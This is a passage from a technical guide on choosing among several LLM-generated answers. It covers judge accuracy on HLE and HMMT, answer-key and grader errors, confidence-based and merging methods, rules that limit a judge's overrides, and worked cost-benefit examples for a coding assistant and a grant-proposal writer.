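With 16 candidates, Gemini wrote at least one right answer on 65.7% of the HLE questions, and the aspect-wise tournament chose a right one on 79% of those. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, the tournament chose a right answer on 90% of those with at least one. For GPT-5.2, the tournament's figures were 55% on HLE and 97% on HMMT. All these questions have definite answers, so the contrast fits the idea that mathematics is easier for judges to check. But right answers may also have been rarer among the HLE candidates, and some were probably lucky guesses, which a judge can't easily recognize as right from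 the reasoning.

Judges did little better than chance in a harder test in *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote 50 answers to each of 649 HLE questions, and seven LLMs scored them. *FUSE* had excluded every question for which none of the 50 answers was correct, so a perfect selector would have scored 100%.

| How the system chose | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random answer | 52.1 |
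| Highest average score from the seven judges | 51.4 |
| Highest score from the best single judge | 53.5 |
| FUSE | 54.3 |

FUSE estimates each judge's reliability from how the judges agree with one another, without using the answer key, but it recovered less than 5% of the possible gain. On 123 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, averaging nine judges' scores raised accuracy from 53.3% to 63.8%. The two tests started from nearly the same accuracy but used different models to write and judge the answers, so the subject isn't the only possible cause of the difference.

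Kankariya and Arık tested their system on all 2,500 questions. It answers each one in four ways: step-by-step reasoning, planning, a debate with a critic, and a judge's choice among eight attempts. Another LLM call then picks one of the four answers. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the four methods scored 48.4%, the final choice scored 49.9%, and at least one of the four answers was right on 56.0% of questions. A majority vote among 16 ordinary answers scored about 46%.

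How much the selector helped depended on how far the answers disagreed. The table shows results for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash and excludes 36 questions that at least one method failed to answer.

| Different answers among the four | Questions | Ordinary single answer right (%) | At least one of the four right (%) | Selected answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,217 | 51.7 | 52.6 | 52.4 |
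| 2 | 718 | 26.6 | 52.6 | 35.9 |
| 3 | 321 | 11.2 | 38.6 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 208 | 5.8 | 20.7 | 5.8 |

On about half of the questions, all four answers agreed, so selection could not change the result. When all four differed, the selected answer was right 5.8% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a random pick. Selection helped mainly when there were two or three different answers among the four. A subject in which the model's answers usually agree would therefore show little gain from selection, even if its answers are easy to check.

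None of these three studies appears to report its gain by subject. No published result seems to show selection clearly helping on HLE mathematics while harming accuracy on its humanities questions. Few researchers may have looked for this pattern, so the lack of published results is weak evidence against it.

### Other causes of a difference between subjects

**Missing knowledge.** Even without a judge, extra reasoning can help in mathematics and hurt in the humanities. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Yang, Gao and Wu, 2025) tested 15 open models on MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, having them answer first immediately and then after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, but lowered it by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science. Accuracy fell for 11 of the 15 models in history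 and 10 in political science.

Yang and colleagues suggest that reasoning corrects few wrong answers when the model never learned the fact, but still turns some right answers wrong. The models they tested had at most 70 billion parameters and are now old. The losses may be smaller in current models, since QwQ 32B, the only one built mainly for reasoning, gained 4.1 points in history and lost 1.5 in political science.

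These results matter for HLE because many search methods add a judge and also give the model more time to reason. If such a system gains in mathematics and loses in history, the judge may not be responsible for either change. The pattern doesn't explain every result, since physics gained a lot from reasoning on MMLU but had one of the smallest gaps in Sedoc and colleagues' study.

Missing knowledge limits HLE scores, as the gains from search show. Access to a search engine raised the accuracy of Kankariya and Arık's step-by-step method from 40.7% to 55.4% and the share of questions with at least one right answer from 56.0% to 64.6%. Without search, the four methods tended to fail on the same questions. When one failed, each of the others was only about a quarter as likely to succeed as on an average question.

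**Wrong answer keys.** A selector can choose the right answer and still lose a point if the answer key is wrong. One HLE question described a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it, and asked how often the larger model should accept the draft if both are the same model. The key's answer was less than 100% of the time, because of tiny numerical differences between computer operations. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in theory the answer is 100%.

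HLE is especially prone to wrong answer keys because its makers kept questions that models had failed. A question with a wrong key is likely to pass that filter, since a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

Zhai and colleagues confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as released, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections affected only the explanation, which doesn't count toward the score. Seven models gained 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or the answer key changed, and about 8 to 12 points on the full set of text questions. These gains may be somewhat inflated because the reviewers consulted models' answers when checking the keys, although experts made the final decisions.

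The errors also varied by subject. Among the questions that failed the first check, the reviewers judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of those in biology and medicine to be wrong or otherwise unusable. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers and were unsure about most of the rest. They made corrections in only five subjects, not including engineering or the humanities. Humanities questions therefore have fixed intended answers, but some of those answers may be unconfirmed.

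Errors in the answer key can make equal gains look unequal. Suppose selection raises true accuracy from 50% to 60% in two subjects, but the key is wrong for 5% of questions in the first and 35% in the second. If no candidate answer matches a wrong key, the measured gains are 9.5 and 6.5 points. But wrong keys often contain mistakes that models also make. If 30% of baseline answers to the questions with wrong keys match those keys, and selection cuts this to 20%, the measured gains fall to 9.0 and 3.0 points.

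**Errors by the grader.** Even with a correct answer key, the grader can fail to recognize an answer equivalent to the one in the key. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had two LLM graders mark the same answers to 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Across five models, the older grader's scores were 3 to 12 points lower than the newer one's in calculus and 1 to 6 points lower in geometry. On the hardest problems, they ranged from 12 points lower to 4 points higher.

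Two mathematicians checked 100 of the cases in which the graders disagreed about GPT-5's answers. Ballon and colleagues found that 14 involved errors in the dataset. In 96.4% of the others, the older grader was wrong, usually because it didn't recognize that two answers were equivalent, sometimes in cases as simple as a reduced fraction.

This study doesn't show how often graders make mistakes on HLE. But formulas are harder to compare than names or option letters, so errors are probably more common in mathematics and physics than in the humanities. These errors could also distort the measured effect of selection. For example, if the judge tends to choose simplified answers and the key isn't simplified, a poor grader may count correct choices as losses.

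Headroom can also differ between subjects. Low headroom was the main reason Hu's judge lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. Multiple-choice questions make headroom look larger than it is, because a model that guesses 16 times will often hit the right letter. This inflates apparent headroom on HLE more in the humanities than in mathematics, where most questions need a short answer. A judge might then capture less of the apparent headroom in the humanities even if it were equally good at checking both subjects.

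Even a run on all 2,500 questions can't reliably detect small differences between subjects. If selection changes whether the answer is right on 10% of questions, the margin of error for the gain would be about 2 points in mathematics (about 1,025 questions) and 4 points in the humanities (about 225). If accuracy rose 2 points in mathematics and fell 2 in the humanities, the 4-point difference would have a margin of error of 4.5 points, so it could be due to chance.

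If selection truly raised accuracy by 2 points in every subject, again changing 10% of outcomes, at least one of the eight subjects would still show a loss by chance about 70% of the time. Engineering, with about 100 questions, would be the most likely to show one.

### A checklist for a per-subject table

1. **Check what the numbers measure.** Look for the change in the system's final accuracy. A gap between accepted and rejected answers to different questions says little about selection.
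2. **Find the number of answers fixed and broken in each subject.** The margin of error for the gain is roughly 1.96 × √(fixed + broken) ÷ number of questions. With 9 fixed and 14 broken out of 225, the loss is 2.2 points and the margin is 4.2.
3. **Test the difference between subjects directly.** A significant gain in mathematics and a non-significant one in history don't show that the two differ. If the authors noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, correct for all the pairs they could have compared.
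4. **Compare coverage and baseline accuracy.** Without both figures for each subject, a low gain could mean either a poor judge or little headroom.
5. **Separate the judge from the extra reasoning.** Compare the result with a majority vote among the same candidates, and with a single answer that uses the same amount of computation. If the judge is a stronger model, have it answer the questions alone as well.
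6. **Compare subjects within the same format.** Report multiple-choice and short-answer questions separately.
7. **Repeat the analysis on questions with confirmed keys.** If too few remain in a subject, leave that subject out of the comparison.
8. **Have an expert read every answer whose grade changed.** Only these answers affect the gain. In the example under item 2, that means 23 answers instead of 225.
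9. **Sort the questions by how a selector could check them.** Do this before looking at the results, and put a history question that the judge can settle from a quoted passage in a different group from one that depends on an obscure date. If checkability explains the gains, they should differ between these groups even within one subject.

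## Giving the judge something to check, or doing without it

If an audit shows that a judge picks little better than chance, a developer can try giving it more concrete questions, training examples, or less power to change the answer before abandoning search. The system can also choose or merge answers without a judge, or write one answer and spend the money on improving it.

### Turning a vague request into requirements

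A judge that can't tell which of two programs is better may still be able to tell whether each one saves its results to the right file. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a system called MADE on this idea. One LLM splits the user's request into yes-or-no requirements, and another writes four solutions. The judge marks each requirement as met or unmet and explains what is missing. The system keeps the solutions that meet the most requirements, revises them using the judge's comments, and repeats this for three rounds.

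On DevAI, a set of software projects, MADE met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for GPT-Pilot, the best of three existing coding agents. The best of MADE's first four solutions already met 48.5%, so the later rounds of search added only 13.4 of the 22 points between them. It is unclear whether the judge used the same requirements as the grader, because Zhao and colleagues describe the judge's list both as defined in advance and as written by an LLM.

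Search worked better when it used the judge's comments as well as its scores. On a chart-drawing benchmark scored out of 100, a single attempt averaged 46.2, search with scores alone reached 54.3, and search with both reached 59.9. The same judge also gave the final grades, so the gains may partly reflect its preferences.

Zhao and colleagues didn't compare a judge that uses a list with one that doesn't. Kwok and colleagues came closer to that comparison. They asked a judge three questions about an agent's work: whether it met the specification, whether the output had the right format, and whether the logs were free of errors. With any one question, the judge ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 75.2% to 76.4% of the time. Averaging all three raised this to 78.3%. Some of that small gain may come from averaging more judgments, whatever the questions were.

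A list of requirements can miss much of what makes an answer good. As MADE's share of requirements met rose, the number of DevAI tasks it solved completely fell from two to one out of 55, and GPT-Pilot solved three. A score that counts requirements equally can rank a program that meets nine out of ten but doesn't start above one that works and meets eight. Requirements also capture little of how the parts fit together. A grant proposal can have a clear aim, a detailed method and a balanced budget, but the method may not be able to answer the research question.

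Making some requirements compulsory solves only the first problem. Once several candidates meet every requirement, the list can't rank them, and the system needs another way to choose.

### Improving the judge

Finer scores reduce ties, but they can turn harmless ones into errors. In one example from Kwok and colleagues, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. The researchers had a judge compare a successful attempt with a failed one 100 times.

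| How the judge scored the attempts | Successful attempt ahead | Tie | Failed attempt ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score from 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Probability-weighted average, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Probability-weighted average, 1 to 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 |

If the system breaks ties at random, the coarse judge picks correctly 56% of the time and the finest one 77%. If the system instead keeps its baseline answer after a tie, the coarse judge fixes 12% of wrong baselines and replaces no right ones, while the finest judge fixes 77% of wrong baselines but replaces 23% of right ones. The coarse judge is then better when the baseline is right in more than about 74% of such pairs. These figures come from a single pair of attempts, so only the direction of the trade-off carries over to other tasks.

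Repeating each judgment 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, with most of the gain coming from the early repetitions. Kwok and colleagues then combined finer-grained scores, eight repetitions and three criteria to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench V2. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect selector would have reached 92.1%. The judge, which could read the agent's logs, recovered 38% of the possible gain.

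If a developer has past examples with known scores, fitting the judge to them may help more. In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) treat the judge as a program that includes an LLM prompt, code for extracting evidence and rules for adjusting scores. They had a coding model rewrite this program for 20 rounds to bring its scores closer to the true rewards on simulated clothing purchases. They then froze the judge and used it to guide 40 rounds of changes to an agent that shopped for other products.

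On new shopping tasks, agents developed with the fitted judge made exactly the right purchase 50.6% of the time, compared with 37.2% with a fixed-rubric judge and 24.8% when the coding model chose among its own versions of the agent. The fitted judge's advantage was much smaller, 34.2% against 32.6%, when the search began with an agent already optimized for clothing.

In one task, a customer wanted an ivory and blue rug measuring 2 feet 3 inches by 6 feet for under $130, and the agent bought an otherwise matching rug that was 2 by 8 feet for $100. The true reward was 0.83. The fixed-rubric judge gave 0.32 and listed the price as a problem, though it was within budget. The fitted judge gave 0.83 and listed only the size.

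When Teng and colleagues removed the LLM from the fitted judge, its score predictions remained just as accurate. The coding model had used the labeled examples to write much of the scoring rule as ordinary code, which made the task more checkable. This may not work when no simple rule explains the scores. It could also fail when the rule changes, a case they didn't test. For example, a judge fitted to one funder's decisions could mislead applicants to another.

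Calibration on single answers also may not hold once the system selects among several, because selection favors overrated answers. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), 92% of individual answers with a confidence of 80% to 90% were correct, compared with only 78% of answers in that range that had been chosen as the best of 32. Developers should therefore calibrate on selected answers, using the same number of candidates as in deployment.

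### Limiting what the judge can overrule

A weak judge does less harm if it needs evidence to replace the default answer. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* tested this on HotpotQA, the source of the 30 multi-document questions mentioned earlier. The system had four candidates for each question and returned the majority answer by default. The judge's choice could replace the majority answer only if the choice appeared word for word in the documents and the majority answer didn't. If neither appeared, the system could use a newly written answer that appeared in the documents.

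| How the system chose | 30 questions, exact match (%) | 300 questions, exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 13.3 | 15.3 |
| Majority vote | 20.0 | 15.3 |
| Judge with full control | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| Changes only with evidence | 26.7 | 17.3 |

On 30 questions, the judge with full control got three right, majority vote got six and the evidence rule got eight. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. On 300 questions, the judge did about as well as majority vote, with 47 right answers against 46. The evidence rule got 52 right, correcting six of majority vote's errors without adding any. The larger test is better evidence for the rule, but it doesn't support the claim that a judge with full control does harm.

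Besides limiting the judge, the rule generated another answer and checked it, which accounted for part of the benefit. In the smaller test, it kept the majority answer on 22 questions, used the judge's choice on four and a newly written answer on the other four. On grade-school mathematics, it never used the judge's choice, and it returned a newly calculated and checked answer when one was available. It was right on 58.2% of those problems, compared with 56.8% for the judge and 55.8% for majority vote.

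Word-for-word matching rejects correct paraphrases and accepts names that appear in the documents but don't answer the question. For example, if a question asks which of two directors was born first, both names will probably appear, so the system will keep the majority answer even when it is wrong.

On open-ended tasks, there may be no document to check the answer against. A developer could instead require the judge's preferred draft to win by a wide margin, or abstain when the judge is unsure. Neither rule helps if the judge is confidently wrong, so the developer should still count how many good answers the judge replaces.

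### Choosing by similarity or certainty

*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) replaces exact matches with similarity for essays and programs, where majority vote doesn't work. It measures how many words, word pairs and three-word sequences any two candidates share. It then repeatedly splits the candidates into two groups and keeps the larger, until no clear division remains. Finally, it returns the answer most similar to the others in the remaining group.

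Another method uses the generating model's own certainty. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far the model's token probabilities at each step are from being equal:

self-certainty = −average of ln(V × p)

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, p is each token's probability, and the average covers all tokens at all steps. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 2.08, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.12, and equal probabilities give zero. The system returns the answer with the highest score and needs no further model calls.

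Choi and Li compared several selectors, each choosing from 16 candidates. Qwen and CodeLlama models with 7 billion parameters wrote the answers. The perplexity method picks the answer whose tokens were most probable on average under the model.

| How the system chose | Code, Qwen (%) | Code, CodeLlama (%) | Mathematics, Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 69.9 | 18.3 | 71.0 |
| LLM judge | 65.2 | 7.3 | 74.7 |
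| Self-certainty | 55.5 | 4.3 | 67.0 |
| Lowest perplexity | 73.2 | 33.5 | 78.0 |
| ModeX | 75.6 | 32.3 | 78.0 |
| Reward model | – | – | 82.0 |

ModeX beat the LLM judge in all three columns, and the judge made results worse on code. But choosing by perplexity did about as well as ModeX. Choi and Li also left out majority vote, the obvious comparison for mathematics.

ModeX also slightly raised scores for news summaries, but these scores measure word overlap with a reference summary. That may favor ModeX, which itself selects by word overlap, and no human raters judged the summaries. Choi and Li did not test stories, advice or other tasks judged by people's preferences. Choosing the most typical answer could hurt on such tasks, because the best story may be the one least like the others. Like majority vote, ModeX will return a widely shared mistake.

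Studies disagree about whether a model's certainty is a good basis for selecting answers. Kang and colleagues report that self-certainty works on open-ended tasks, including code, while Choi and Li found that selecting by it did worse than taking a single answer. The two studies may not have tested the same score, since Choi and Li describe self-certainty as a measure based only on the tokens the model chose. Perplexity did well in Choi and Li's test, but a similar measure did worse than a single answer in Hariri and colleagues' test. Developers should audit these scores as carefully as they would a judge's scores.

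Kang and colleagues found that self-certainty alone did worse than majority vote on mathematics problems with clear answers, so they use it to weight the votes. An answer ranked r out of N by self-certainty gets a weight of (N − r + 1)^p. A higher p gives the most certain answers more influence. With p = 2, the weights are the same as those Ji and colleagues use to combine votes with judge rankings.

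Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that reasoning models tend to give the same few high values. Even after training that penalized overconfidence, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model struggled to report lower confidence on hard questions.

### Merging the candidates

An LLM can also read all the candidates and write a new answer that combines their strengths. This can help when one candidate has the best explanation and another has the best example. *Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, D'souza and colleagues, 2025) calls this method Fusion-of-N and compares it with best-of-N selection by a reward model.

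Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model, beat best-of-N in 9 of 11 languages by merging five of its own answers to open-ended prompts. In translation, merging beat best-of-N in all 10 languages and beat even the best single candidate in German, Russian and Chinese. On grade-school mathematics, merging did worse than best-of-N in 6 of 7 languages, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Merging can't improve a number that is already correct, and it may introduce a mistake from another candidate.

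GPT-4o graded the open-ended answers and an automatic measure scored the translations, so the study doesn't show that people preferred the merged versions. Merging also requires a capable model. With small models, Khairi and colleagues got better results by having the model score the candidates than by having it merge them.

Other research supports merging in translation but questions its advantage in reasoning. *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation* (2024) finds that combining parts of candidate translations beats choosing one, with 5 to 200 candidates. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites evidence that merged answers often just copy one candidate, and argues that a model trained to select can do as well as merging.

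Merging can also fail in more mundane ways. *Thomson* (2026) instructs the model not to mention the candidates when merging, because phrases such as "combining the best of both responses" otherwise end up in the answer. It also instructs the model to ignore the candidates' formatting, which the model would otherwise copy. More seriously, the model may combine parts that don't belong together, such as the hypothesis from one research plan and the experiment from another.

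### Spending the money on one answer

Sometimes a single answer is the best option, especially when a better model is available. Kwok and colleagues took one attempt from each of three models on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, and had a judge choose among them. The chosen attempts solved 78.2% of the issues, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three models alone. Solving those seven additional issues took three attempts and at least 72 judgments per issue across the whole set. That may be worthwhile if each solved issue is valuable, but for many teams the best model alone would be enough.

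Money saved by generating fewer candidates can pay for information the model lacks. On Humanity's Last Exam, giving Kankariya and Arık's system a search engine improved its results far more than choosing among its answers did. On other tasks, the missing information can come from an expert or a conversation with the user.

Repeated revision without new information is riskier. When Choi and Li had Qwen revise its programs four times using its own feedback, the share that passed the tests fell from 69.9% to 26.2%.

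Even a perfect judge can't make up for weak candidates. In another of Teng and colleagues' tests, a program had to push a T-shaped block onto a target. The fitted judge calculated the overlap exactly and always picked the best program available. The final programs still covered only 77% of the target on average, so further improvement required better programs.

### A coding assistant

Suppose a team is building an assistant that fixes software issues. The team uses hidden tests to grade five candidate fixes for each of 500 past issues. The first candidate is right on 350 issues. On another 60, the first is wrong but at least one of the others is right, so the headroom is 12 percentage points.

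If the judge can choose freely, its capture rate is 50% and its harm rate is 6%. The team also tries a rule that allows a switch from the first candidate only when it fails the project's existing tests and another candidate passes them. The judge then chooses among the candidates that pass. The rule lowers the capture rate to 40% but cuts the harm rate to 0.6%. Finally, the team tries a stronger model, whose single attempt costs about as much as five ordinary attempts.

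| Option | Fixed | Broken | Gain (points) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chooses freely | 30 | 21 | +1.8 | ±2.8 |
| Changes only after a failed test | 24 | 2 | +4.4 | ±2.0 |
| One attempt by a stronger model | 45 | 33 | +2.4 | ±3.5 |

The team should choose the second option. It fixes fewer issues than the unrestricted judge but breaks almost none, and its gain is the only one clearly above zero. It can also take far fewer attempts than the table suggests, because the system needs more candidates only when the first one fails a test. If that happens on 100 of the 500 issues, the system makes 900 attempts instead of 2,500.

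### A grant-proposal writer

Another team is building a system that writes grant proposals. It has the system write four drafts for each of 50 past funding calls, and experienced reviewers rate them from 0 to 100 without seeing the judge's scores. Within a call, the ratings have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.15 with them. Using the earlier formula, the expected gain from choosing the best of eight drafts is

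0.15 × 6 × 1.42 = 1.3 points

With only 200 drafts, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.01 to 0.31, so the true gain could be anywhere from zero to 2.6 points.

A program can check the page limit and whether the budget adds up, and an LLM can check that every required section is present. If a draft fails any of these checks, the system can fix that draft, so these problems don't justify writing eight drafts.

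The team then tries asking applicants ten questions about their plans before writing one draft. In a blind comparison, this raises the reviewers' ratings by an average of 5 points. For best-of-8 selection to match that gain, the judge's within-prompt correlation would have to rise from 0.15 to about 0.59. The team should therefore use the questions and the checks on formal requirements, without the judge. Merging several drafts might be worth a separate blind test.
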